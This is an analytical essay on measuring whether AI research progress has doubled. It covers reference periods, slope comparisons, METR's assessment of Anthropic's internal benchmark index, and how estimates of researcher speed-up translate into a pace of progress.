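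Anthropic's "fastest extended rate" rises with each new record and never falls, but it stops rising once AI contributes significantly to the research. In the table, if AI's contribution became significant at the end of Year 1, the reference rate would stay at 10 points. If the company recognised that contribution only at the end of Year 4, and a single year counted as extended progress, the rate would be 33.8 points and the multiple for Year 5 would be only 1.5.

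### The average or the fastest rate

An average over a long period uses more data than one over a short burst, so a single misjudged model affects it less. When METR first noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, only six models supported the faster estimate, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

The average can be misleading if the pace changed partway through. The ECI rose by 8 points a year from December 2021 to April 2024 and by 15 points a year from then until June 2026, which averages to about 11 points a year. The pace since 2024 has been steady, but it is 1.3 times that average, so it looks like a continuing acceleration. The threshold based on the average would be about 23 points a year, which is almost three times the older pace but only one and a half times the newer one.

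A company that uses the fastest past rate avoids a false alarm when progress merely returns to a speed it has reached before. But its threshold is likely to be too high, because the highest of several uncertain measurements tends to be an overestimate. Suppose the true pace is a steady 10 points a year, and researchers measure it in five periods with a standard error of 2 points. The highest of the five measurements will average about 12.3, so a threshold of twice that rate will be almost 25 points a year instead of 20. With ten periods, the threshold will be about 26. Anthropic's requirement of at least three model generations reduces the error in each measurement, but some of the bias remains.

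Using the fastest past rate as the reference can also hide an acceleration if that rate came from a temporary burst. Suppose the time horizon goes back to doubling every seven months, as *METR Time Horizons* expected. If AI then doubles the pace of progress, the time horizon will again double every three and a half months, as it did during the burst. The pace multiple will be 2 against the seven-month trend but 1 against the fastest past rate, so a company using the fastest rate will not detect the acceleration.

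### The observed past or an expected rate

A company can estimate how fast AI would be progressing now without AI's help, instead of using its past rate of progress. This is a better test of whether automated research is speeding up progress, because it accounts for other causes, such as extra chips.

The expected rate can also fall. In the 9-fold example, if growth in training compute slows from 3-fold to 2-fold, the expected rate is 6-fold and the threshold is 36-fold. If the contribution from better methods depends partly on growing compute and also slows to 2-fold, the expected rate is 4-fold and the threshold is 16-fold. Growing 16-fold in a year is just 1.3 times as fast as the old 9-fold pace, so the company could cross the threshold with an acceleration that outsiders would barely notice.

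The fall could be just as large for time horizons. *METR Time Horizons* cites research that found training compute and time horizons both grew 3- to 4-fold a year in the past. If time horizons keep following compute that closely and compute growth slows to 2-fold a year, the expected doubling time would be one year. The ordinary seven-month trend would then have a pace multiple of 1.7.

The company should arguably act in these cases, since AI is making up for the missing chips, but safety teams have no less time than before. A threshold meant to protect their time should therefore use the rate observed in the past, while an expected rate is better for finding out how much AI contributes.

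The expected rate is also much harder to check. Suppose effective compute grows 81-fold in a year. An analyst who thinks it would have grown 6-fold without AI gets a pace multiple of about 2.5, and one who thinks it would have grown 12-fold gets about 1.8. Even if they agree on every measurement, they will disagree about whether progress has doubled. A company could narrow the dispute by publishing, before the year begins, how much it expects its compute and staff to grow and how much progress it expects from them.

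Anthropic uses both rates, but the dispute over the expected rate remains, because a company that overestimates progress without AI will still set its threshold too high.

### Where the period without AI ends

AI's contribution to research has grown gradually, so any date for when it became significant is partly arbitrary. Suppose a company's models would gain 10 points a year without AI, and AI's help adds 1 point in 2024, 3 points in 2025 and 10 points in 2026. Progress in 2026 is then twice as fast as in 2023, but only about 1.5 times as fast as in 2025, because the 2025 rate already includes part of the acceleration.

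This favours an early end date, but a period that ends too early leaves out advances that people made later without much help from AI. A period that ends in 2023 excludes reasoning models, so the jump they brought would count as acceleration even though AI tools probably contributed little to it. A late end date includes such advances and keeps the comparison within the years with the best data.

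The choice of reference period could change Anthropic's threshold by a factor of about two. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph of Anthropic's internal index and gives the recent trend as 29 points a year. METR found that trend to be 1.9 times the earlier rate, so the earlier rate was about 15 points a year. Doubling that gives a threshold of about 30. But Bot Mutiny reports that METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025, so someone could argue that the start of the faster trend belongs to the period without significant AI contributions. If that early part covered three model generations, the record would be 29 points a year and the threshold would be 58.

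Anthropic's policy leaves the decision to the company. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on each risk report. A late end date raises the threshold, which makes the company less likely to have to obtain an outside review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request a review in other cases.

A company could reduce this conflict of interest by fixing the date before anyone calculates the multiple. Its records of how much code AI wrote and how many experiments it ran would give some basis for choosing the date, and an outside reviewer with access to them could make the choice. If the records support several dates, the company could publish a multiple for each.

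### Whether Anthropic raised its threshold

In 2024, Anthropic's reference rate was an average, but it now has to be at least the fastest extended rate. If researchers measure both the same way, the fastest stretch of a period can't be slower than the period's average, so the change can't lower the threshold.

How far the threshold rose depends partly on when AI's contributions became significant, which Anthropic has not specified. If that happened after 2025, the reference period includes the fast progress since 2024. For the world's best models, the required rate then rises from about 16 to 30 points a year on the ECI, and from about 13-fold to about 290-fold a year on the time horizon. The pace of progress had already roughly doubled, so doubling it again means about four times the older pace. If AI's contributions were already significant in early 2024, the reference period covers only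 earlier years and the threshold rises much less.

The effect of the new rule also depends on whose models count. If Anthropic uses only its own models, and nostalgebraist is right that their progress did not speed up in 2024, the fastest rate before late 2025 may be close to the earlier average. The new rule would then make little difference.

The best reason to raise the reference rate is that the old one would soon have stopped separating the effect of automated research from other causes. Suppose the best models gained 8 points a year before 2024, new training methods raised this to 15, and AI's help then raised it to 16.5. Against the old rate, the pace multiple is 2.1, even though AI contributed only 1.5 of the 8.5 extra points. Against the newer rate, it is 1.1, which is a fairer measure of what AI added. Another reason is that recent trends might predict future progress better than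 trends from before 2024, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* noted in March 2025.

The higher reference rate still helps, even though Anthropic's policy already requires automation to plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. A company that applied this condition strictly would not count the 16.5-point year, because AI caused less than a fifth of the increase. But "plausibly" and "substantial" leave a lot of room for judgement.

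A more serious objection is that safety teams and regulators need time to prepare defences, whatever causes progress to speed up. Since 2024, they have had about half as much time for each step of progress as they had before. A threshold of four times the older pace would let that time shrink to a quarter of its pre-2024 length before the company had to respond.

The higher reference rate is therefore justified for Anthropic's stated aim of detecting the onset of recursive self-improvement, provided the company also states the rate and the end date it uses. But the higher rate is a poor guide to whether defences can keep up. Anthropic has suggested it might add an earlier, less demanding threshold, and double the 2018–2024 average would be a natural candidate.

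### The reference period in a forecasting study

METR (2025) also used the period from 2018 to 2024 in a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten superforecasters, who have unusually accurate forecasting records, estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration. This was formally defined as effective compute growing, in some two-year period before 2029, by as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

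This test requires a pace multiple of 3 for two years, which is harder to meet than Anthropic's test of double the pace for one year. It amounts to six years of growth at the reference rate, which is 9⁶, or about 530,000-fold, if that rate is 9-fold a year, and 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion-fold, if it is 35-fold. The two years also had to end before 2029, so they had to begin by the start of 2027. An acceleration that began later would count only if it was more than threefold.

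METR's summary described the acceleration differently, as making the past three years' progress, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5, every year. This moves the reference period to roughly August 2022 to August 2025, which includes more than a year of faster progress after April 2024. Based on the ECI's slopes, the best models gained about 33 points in those three years, so they would have to gain about 33 points a year to meet the summary's description. Tripling the pre-April 2024 rate of 8 points a year would require only 24 points a year. A forecaster who had the summary's version in mind was therefore judging a considerably less likely event. METR found signs that participants had interpreted the concepts differently.

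The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. When they assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. METR called these figures only suggestive because they come from 18 people, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

Both groups thought physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate much and that post-training improvements were the most likely to speed up. Post-training is also the weakest part of Anthropic's 35-fold estimate. If training compute and algorithms kept their usual pace, tripling the overall pace of progress would require post-training to contribute roughly 3,700-fold a year instead of 3-fold, which is about seven and a half times its usual pace on a logarithmic scale.

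The study tried to include post-training gains by defining two models as equal in performance if a hypothetical panel of experts would judge them equal in economic value. This avoids the limits of text-prediction tests, which miss the gains from reasoning models. But under this definition the forecasters had no measured rate of progress for 2018 to 2024, so they had to estimate the past rate as well as the future one.

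## Testing whether progress has doubled

A company that has chosen a measure of progress and a reference period can test for a doubling by comparing the measure's recent slope with its slope over the reference period. Because scores are noisy and new models arrive weeks or months apart, the company can detect a doubling only well after it happens. When METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026, about a year after the company's progress sped up, it estimated a pace multiple of about 2 but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

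### Dividing one slope by another

An analyst plots each model's score against its date and fits a straight line to the models from the reference period. The slope of that line, in points per year, is the reference rate. The slope of a second line, fitted to the recent models, is the current rate. The pace multiple is the current rate divided by the reference rate. For time horizons or effective compute, the analyst uses logarithms of the scores, so that growth at a constant percentage rate forms a straight line.

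In an invented example, four models released six months apart score 100, 109, 114 and 123, and their best-fit line rises 14.8 points a year. The next four, released three months apart, score 125, 131, 141 and 146, and their line rises 29.2 points a year, so the pace multiple is about 2.0. Using only the first and last model of each group would give 1.8. The fitted lines are more reliable because an error in any one score affects them less.

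Each slope still has a standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value:

standard error of a slope = s / √(sum of (date − average date)²)

Here s is the scatter, the typical distance of a score from the line. The estimate of the slope is more precise with less scatter, more models or a longer window.

Errors in both slopes widen the interval around the pace multiple. If the reference rate is estimated at 15 points a year but could be anything from 12 to 18, a current rate of exactly 30 gives a multiple between 1.7 and 2.5. All of that uncertainty comes from the reference period, so a company that measured its past progress poorly cannot get a precise multiple by collecting more data on recent models.

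### Why the answer comes late

A simple calculation gives a sense of the delay. For illustration, it uses a reference rate known to be exactly 15 points a year, scores that scatter by 2 points around the trend, and six models evenly spaced over a recent window of T years. The standard error of the recent slope is then about 2.4/T points a year.

A common rule is to accept a difference once it reaches two standard errors. Doubled progress means 30 points a year, 15 more than the reference rate. Two standard errors shrink to 15 points a year when T is about 0.32 years, or roughly four months, and smaller differences take longer to establish.

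| Telling a pace multiple of 2 from | Difference in slope | Time needed | Reference progress in that time at double pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 points a year | About 4 months | About 8 months |
| 1.5 | 7.5 points a year | About 8 months | About 16 months |
| 1.75 | 3.75 points a year | About 15 months | About 30 months |

The comparison with 1.5 matters more for a threshold of doubled progress, because a company near it will often know that it has sped up but not by how much. By the time the company can rule out 1.5, its safety teams will have had eight months to deal with sixteen months of reference progress.

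These delays are optimistic. With windows of exactly these lengths, the test will miss about half of all true doublings, because random errors will push the measured slope below the required level. To catch about five in six, the company needs three standard errors, which takes almost six months for the first comparison and more than eleven for the second. The assumed scatter may also be too small. Anthropic's interval for Claude Opus 5 implies a standard error of about 2.4 points, which would lengthen every delay by a fifth.

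The reference rate is also not known exactly. If the company measures it from six models over nineteen months, with the same scatter, distinguishing a doubling from no change still takes about four months, but distinguishing a doubling from a 1.5-fold increase takes almost ten.

Testing 24 models instead of six shortens the eight months in the table to just over four, but only if the models' errors are independent. A company that tests 24 versions of the same model on the same benchmarks will repeat many of the same errors.

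A gradual acceleration further delays detection. If the pace climbs steadily from 15 to 30 points a year over twelve months, a line fitted to those months rises 22.5 points a year, only 1.5 times the starting pace, even though progress is twice as fast by the end. The slope matches the pace at the middle of the window, six months earlier. A shorter window would give a more current but less precise estimate.

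### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) applied the slope comparison to data that no outsider had seen. Anthropic had invited METR to examine its records and interview its staff, and METR held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny reports that the work ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people.

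METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures from the main training runs and from reinforcement learning, and the training compute used for each. It also saw staffing figures, data on how employees used AI, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so their scores came from Anthropic. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. On the same day, METR published a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report.

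The main benchmark result uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal index. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace multiple | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 | None reported |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

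The main analysis is good evidence that Anthropic's scores started rising faster, but weak evidence that their pace doubled. Its interval for the multiple lies well above 1 but contains both 1.5 and 2.5. That is about as precise as one could expect, since, under the illustrative assumptions above, six models from a nineteen-month reference period and six from the following year would give an interval of roughly 1.5 to 2.5 if the true multiple were 2.

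The overall judgement covers Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks as of October 2026. It is not an average of the other rows, and it also rests on evidence that Anthropic did not allow METR to publish. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most, but not all, of the METR team shared the judgement.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI might account for about 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted that guess into a pace multiple of 1.7 due to AI alone.

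Descriptions of the result use different reference periods. METR's headline estimate uses the nineteen months from March 2024. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes a sentence from METR's report that equates the past year's benchmark progress with that of the two years from October 2023. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, compared the past year with the twelve months before it. All three can be right only if Anthropic's models improved at a fairly steady rate from late 2023 to October 2025. If they improved faster in the second of those two years than in the first, Cotra's comparison would give a lower multiple than the other two.

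### The break date and the shape of the change

Comparing two slopes requires deciding where the first period ends and the second begins. If an index rises 15 points a year until October 2025 and 29 points a year for the next twelve months, the true multiple is 1.9. An analyst who puts the break in July 2025 includes three slow months in the recent period, which lowers its average to about 26 points a year and the multiple to 1.7. An analyst who puts the break in January 2026 includes three fast months in the reference period, and the multiple is again 1.7.

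Putting the break in the wrong place hides part of a real acceleration. But choosing the date with the highest multiple is unreliable, because in noisy data a single lucky score can determine which date that is. An analyst who tries many dates and keeps the one with the highest multiple will sometimes find an acceleration in a steady trend. In its study of the 2024 acceleration, Epoch AI guarded against this with a statistical criterion that penalises extra breaks, adding a break to a trend only if it improved the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

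nostalgebraist found that the late-2025 break in the AECI also appears in the public scores of Anthropic's models on Epoch AI's index, though the data are sparse. This makes the break less likely to be a product of Anthropic's choice of benchmarks.

A single jump can also look like faster progress. Suppose a company's models improve by 15 points a year, but one model released halfway through the year scores 8 points above the trend, and its successors keep that advantage. A line fitted to six evenly spaced models from that year rises about 25 points a year, 1.7 times the underlying rate. The models improved at the same rate before and after the jump, so a line fitted to the following year would return to 15 points a year. A move to a much larger model could produce a pattern like this.

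The two explanations imply different scores for later models. Six months after the last of those six models, a company that sustained a pace of 25 points a year would have gained about 12.5 points, while a company back at its old pace would have gained 7.5. This 5-point difference is more than twice the assumed scatter, so one or two more models could help a great deal in telling the explanations apart.

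### Released and unreleased models

Anthropic had the further models but had not released them. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledged in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, on released models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible. Mowshowitz also reported that they raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

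The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The unreleased models are more useful as evidence about the trend's shape, because they come at its end, where a jump and a lasting acceleration differ most.

There is a good case for counting models that a company has not yet released. A threshold for automated research concerns what happens inside the company, where employees use the newest models before anyone else can. Outsiders who wait for releases add the time between internal use and release to the delay of the test itself, and they miss any model that the company never releases.

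Unreleased models have no release date, so METR used the day when most Anthropic employees gained access. Mixing the two kinds of date can make steady progress look faster. For example, suppose a company releases one model a year, each scoring 15 points higher than the last. If an analyst dates the latest model by internal access, two months before its release, and all the others by release, the latest gain seems to have taken ten months instead of twelve. The pace then appears to be 18 points a year, 1.2 times the true rate. An analyst can avoid this by using the date of internal access for every model, including those from the reference period.

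An analyst should also choose models by the same rule in both periods. If a company counts only its released models before October 2025 but every internal model afterwards, the recent group may include strong experimental systems that have no counterparts in the earlier one. Even among released models, an analyst can count all of them, only those that set a new record, or only the main numbered versions. Epoch AI tried several of these options, and its broad conclusions about the 2024 acceleration did not change. METR's 95% interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models, according to Brinsa, so it understates the total uncertainty.

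### Difficult tasks and tuning to benchmarks

The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from varying the assumed distribution of task difficulty. METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the scores don't determine which is right. A value of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic's progress hardly accelerated, while 2.9 would mean that its pace almost tripled.

The assumption has so much influence because Anthropic's models now succeed at most of the tasks in its benchmarks. Near the top of a test, small differences in score correspond to large differences in ability. On a benchmark with a steepness of 0.1, a rise from 95% to 98% corresponds to 9.5 index points, while a rise from 95% to 97% corresponds to 5.3. The last percentage point, which could come from a few badly written questions, makes up almost half of the gain. The newest models score closest to the top, so the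 problem affects the recent slope much more than the reference slope.

Tuning to benchmarks could also cause errors. If a developer trains its models on tasks very similar to the tests, their scores will rise more than their general ability. METR gave this as one reason its estimate could be too high, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

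Tuning exaggerates an acceleration only if the amount of tuning has increased. If real ability rises 15 points a year in both periods, and tuning adds 2 points a year in the first and 8 in the second, the measured rates are 17 and 23, a ratio of about 1.4 even though real progress did not accelerate. A constant amount of tuning makes an acceleration look smaller. If real progress doubles from 15 to 30 points a year and tuning adds 3 points a year in both periods, the measured ratio is about 1.8 instead of 2. To judge the bias, one would need to know how Anthropic's training changed in late 2025.

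### One company or the whole industry

The estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One of METR's two explanations for the gap is that the Anthropic-only analysis understates how fast the company's models were improving before October 2025. That would make the later acceleration look too large, and 1.4 would be more accurate. With the recent trend still at 29 points a year, a multiple of 1.4 would mean a reference rate of about 21 points a year instead of 15.

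The other reading is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The competitors' scores would then exaggerate their models' abilities, so including them would distort the comparison, and 1.9 would be the better estimate for Anthropic. Tests that no developer had seen would help to decide between the readings, because heavily tuned models' scores should drop the most on them.

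The delay between OpenAI's break in 2024 and Anthropic's suggests a third possibility, that Anthropic was late to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. nostalgebraist asked why the second break needed a new explanation, such as help from coding agents, when nobody had explained the first one that way. If the two breaks had separate causes that affected everyone, the best models in the industry would now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, but public scores have not been rising that fast.

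The argument is a strong objection to attributing the whole multiple of 1.9 to automated research, and it fits METR's view that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. It explains the later period less well. Anthropic released a model that could reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the argument holds only if the large-scale version of this training came some months later. A single improvement in methods also explains only one change of pace, after which progress should be steady. If Anthropic's slope keeps rising in 2027, a late switch to reasoning models will be a poor explanation.

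Company-only and industry-wide comparisons can both mislead. A company that is catching up can double its own pace by adopting methods that others have already developed. Comparing it with the industry's best models filters out this effect but can also hide a real acceleration. Suppose a company is 10 points behind the leader and starts gaining 30 points a year, while the leader continues to gain 15. The company takes eight months to catch up, and until then the industry's best score rises at its usual rate. An industry-wide test would begin to register the acceleration only after that, and it would then need the usual extra time to distinguish a real change from noise in the scores.

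Industry totals can also accelerate when no company does. In Todd's revenue figures, for example, OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, combined growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to an annualised 8-fold in 2026. That is a pace multiple of 1.8 on a logarithmic scale, even if each company kept growing at a steady rate.

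METR was asked how fast Anthropic was improving its models, so the company's own record is the right place to start. The industry-wide figure is most useful as a check on how much of the change was catching up. That figure is 1.4, far enough below Anthropic's 1.9 that the 1.9 should not be reported without it.

### Well-specified tasks and redacted evidence

METR's estimates apply to well-specified tasks, meaning tasks whose results a computer program or a language model can grade. Much valuable work, such as deciding which research question to pursue, is harder to specify. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considered METR's central finding significant but thought it unclear how well it applied to more complex work.

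The difference could be large. If progress used to be equally fast on well-specified tasks and on all other tasks, and is now 1.9 times as fast on the well-specified ones but no faster on the rest, an index that weighted the two groups equally would show progress at only 1.45 times its old pace. Nobody has a comparable index for messy tasks, so METR's data can neither confirm nor rule out the lower figure.

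The second limit is that readers cannot check most of the case. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose where the redactions were and whether its conclusions depended on them, but wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

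Anthropic justified the redactions by saying the details could help other developers speed up. This is plausible, since any competitor could use a description of what made research faster, but it is also convenient, because the redactions protect the company from criticism of the estimate. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, and wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

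Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that the redacted evidence made a stronger case. That may be so, but METR also reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. The redacted material therefore justifies giving METR's overall judgement some weight beyond the AECI result, but it does not settle whether progress has doubled.

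METR disclosed some other circumstances that bear on its independence. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split. None of this gives a particular reason to think that 1.9 is too high or too low, but the only outside group to have seen the evidence needs Anthropic's permission to see it again.

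## Inferring the pace of progress from researchers' speed-up

A company can estimate how much faster its researchers work with AI, then calculate how much this should speed up progress. This gives an earlier answer than slopes do, because the company can survey its staff within weeks of giving them a new model, while measuring a slope takes months of scores. The calculation also isolates AI's contribution, whereas a slope can steepen just because the company bought more chips.

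The pace multiple is usually much smaller than the researcher speed-up, because progress also depends on computing power. Converting the speed-up into a pace multiple takes two steps, and each requires assuming a value that nobody has measured well.

### From a doubled pace to faster researchers

The first step is to separate progress due to better methods from progress due to larger training runs. If training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, methods have to speed up by more than the overall pace does. In Anthropic's example of 9-fold growth, methods and training compute contribute equally, so methods must improve at three times their old pace to double the overall pace. In its 2024 estimate of 35-fold growth, methods contribute more, so they must improve at about 2.7 times their old pace.

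The second step concerns how researchers improve methods. They need ideas and code, but they also need computing power to run experiments. Economists often describe such a process with a Cobb-Douglas production function, which multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power:

pace of algorithmic progress = (researcher speed-up)^α × (experiment compute)^(1 − α)

All three quantities are relative to their normal trends, so each equals 1 before AI helps. The exponent α, labour's share, measures how strongly progress depends on researchers' work. If both inputs double, the pace doubles. If only researchers get faster and α is 0.5, the pace rises with the square root of their speed-up, so they have to work four times as fast to double it. Tripling it takes a speed-up of 9, and raising it 2.7-fold takes about 7. A company would therefore need a researcher speed-up of roughly 7 to 9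 to double its overall pace.

### Where Cotra and Greenblatt part

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt worked in the other direction, from researchers' speed-up to the pace of progress, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Anthropic had reported that staff using Claude Mythos Preview estimated their productivity gain at about fourfold. Greenblatt set labour's share at 0.55, so a fourfold speed-up would make methods improve about 2.15 times as fast (4^0.55). He also assumed that methods normally account for two-thirds of progress and training compute for one-third. Overall progress would then be about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3). Doubling the pace would take a speed-up of about 5.3-fold.

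In November, Cotra inferred researchers' speed-up from METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. She assumed that methods were improving two to three times as fast as before and that labour and experiment compute mattered about equally, which gave a speed-up of 4 to 9 times. She then raised the figure to about 10 to account for each new improvement being harder to find than the last.

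The two calculations give nearly the same result before that final adjustment. Greenblatt's split between methods and training compute, combined with equal shares for labour and experiments, would give a speed-up of 6.25 instead of 5.3. Greenblatt deliberately left out diminishing returns, so his figure applies at the moment researchers speed up, whereas Cotra wanted to know how fast they must be working after several months at the higher pace.

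An invented example shows how quickly the pace of progress can diverge from researchers' speed-up. Suppose that in a normal year a company's experiment compute triples and its staff grows by a third. If compute and staff have equal weight, research effort doubles, because the square root of 3 × 4/3 is 2. That is just enough for methods to keep improving 3-fold a year, since each 3-fold improvement makes further ones twice as hard to find. AI then makes researchers nine times as fast, which triples the pace.

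Four months later, the company has made a normal year's improvement in methods, so new ideas are twice as hard to find, but ordinary growth in staff and compute has raised research effort only about 1.26-fold. To keep up the pace, AI now has to multiply research effort by 3 × 2 / 1.26, or about 4.8, so the researcher speed-up has to rise from 9 to about 23. If each 3-fold improvement made the next only 1.2 times as hard, and ordinary research effort grew 1.2-fold a year, just enough to offset that, a speed-up of between 11 and 12 would be enough.

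Cotra's adjustment is therefore modest, and she calls the result very uncertain. A constant speed-up also can't sustain a faster pace, because of diminishing returns. If the researchers in the example stayed nine times as fast, progress would gradually slow towards its normal rate. An assessor who ignores this will overestimate the pace some months into an acceleration. Greenblatt's formula converts a speed-up of 10 into a pace multiple of 2.7, while Cotra associates the same speed-up with a multiple of about 2.

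### How much depends on labour's share

Greenblatt thought shares as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7 were somewhat plausible. The table applies his formula to that range. The first three columns of results use his assumption that methods account for two-thirds of normal progress, and the last uses the even split in Anthropic's 9-fold example.

| Labour's share (α) | Pace multiple at a speed-up of 4 | Pace multiple at a speed-up of 10 | Speed-up needed to double the pace | Same, if methods account for half of progress |
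|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 21 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

Depending on the assumptions, a fourfold speed-up can thus mean a modest acceleration or a doubling. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", which implies a speed-up of about 40. Greenblatt doubted this, because on his assumptions a speed-up of 40 would multiply the pace of progress by more than 5. As he understood it, doubling progress would take a speed-up of about 8 in the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the timelines update by Lifland and colleagues.

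A figure near 40 is possible. The table gives 39 for the lowest labour share and an even split, and strong diminishing returns could produce a similar figure with a higher labour share. But Anthropic had not published the model behind its estimate, so outsiders could not tell which assumption led to it. Its survey may also have measured something other than the speed-up in Greenblatt's formula.

Researchers' own accounts suggest that the share is fairly low. Most of those interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the main constraint was the time it takes to run experiments. One pointed to an existing backlog of experiments, which faster researchers would only lengthen.

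If that constraint is tight enough, the Cobb-Douglas function is misleading, because it allows progress to speed up without limit as researchers get faster. A constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function can instead describe inputs that replace each other poorly. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the pace of algorithmic progress is 2 / (1 + 1/S), where S is the researcher speed-up, and it cannot exceed 2 however large S becomes. In the 9-fold example, the overall pace multiple could not exceed 1.5, so no amount of automated research would double the overall pace unless it also found ways to get more from each experiment. Greenblatt thinks Cobb-Douglas is closer to the truth for speed-ups below about 30.

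### Working back from merged code

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to infer the speed-up from records of work instead of opinions. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code a day into the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI did not help with the other half. A Cobb-Douglas function of coding and other work then gives a speed-up of √8, or about 2.8.

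Kwa also varied how easily coding and other work can substitute for each other. If they are poor substitutes (an elasticity of 0.5), more code helps little without more thinking and writing, so researchers spend only 17% of their time coding. AI must then have made coding 23 times as fast for them to produce 8 times the code. If they are good substitutes (an elasticity of 2), researchers spend 83% of their time coding, and AI need only have made coding about 5 times as fast. The overall speed-up is similar in both cases, at about 2.75 times in the first and 2.9 times in the second.

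The estimate is much more sensitive to how valuable the extra code is. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa took a middle value of about 1.8, and dividing by it reduces the 8-fold increase to 4.4-fold. He also assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and got a speed-up of 1.8 to 2.1. AI also makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered with before, such as a web page for browsing a project's results.

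Kwa's central estimate of the speed-up was about 2.5. His colleague Nate Rush was more sceptical. He suggested that code output might have grown only about 2.5-fold after allowing for wordiness and low-value code, which would be a speed-up of about 1.6 by Kwa's formula.

Kwa, citing Greenblatt's labour share, guessed that Anthropic's overall research progress would double at a speed-up of around 3.5. With that labour share, a speed-up of 3.5 does double the pace of algorithmic progress, but Kwa's calculation leaves out growth in training compute, which faster researchers do not affect. Including it lowers the overall pace multiple to about 1.7, and doubling the overall pace requires a speed-up of 5.3. Under Greenblatt's full formula, Kwa's central estimate gives a pace multiple of 1.4, and Rush's lower figure for code output gives 1.2. Eight times as much code is therefore compatible with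 quite a small acceleration, unless AI was also helping a great deal with other work.

### Why staff estimates are weak evidence

Staff surveys include that other work, but respondents may estimate the wrong quantity. The formulas require what Greenblatt calls serial labour acceleration, which is how many times faster researchers would have to do everything, from meetings to coding, to get as much done without AI. Ten times as many researchers would get less done than the original number working ten times as fast, because people have to coordinate and some tasks must follow others.

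A more natural answer is how much longer this week's work would have taken without AI. Suppose a researcher uses AI to make 40 charts in a day, and making them by hand would take 20 days. Without AI, the researcher would have made only the two useful charts, which would also have taken a day. The researcher would truthfully answer that the work would have taken 20 times as long, even though AI saved no time on useful work.

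People can answer even a precise question inaccurately. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes part of this to inexperience with the tools, which would not apply to Anthropic's staff today. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR concluded that the company's survey of model use provided little evidence about overall risk. It criticised the sample size, the wording and the coarseness of the questions, and noted that it had itself struggled to get accurate answers to similar surveys.

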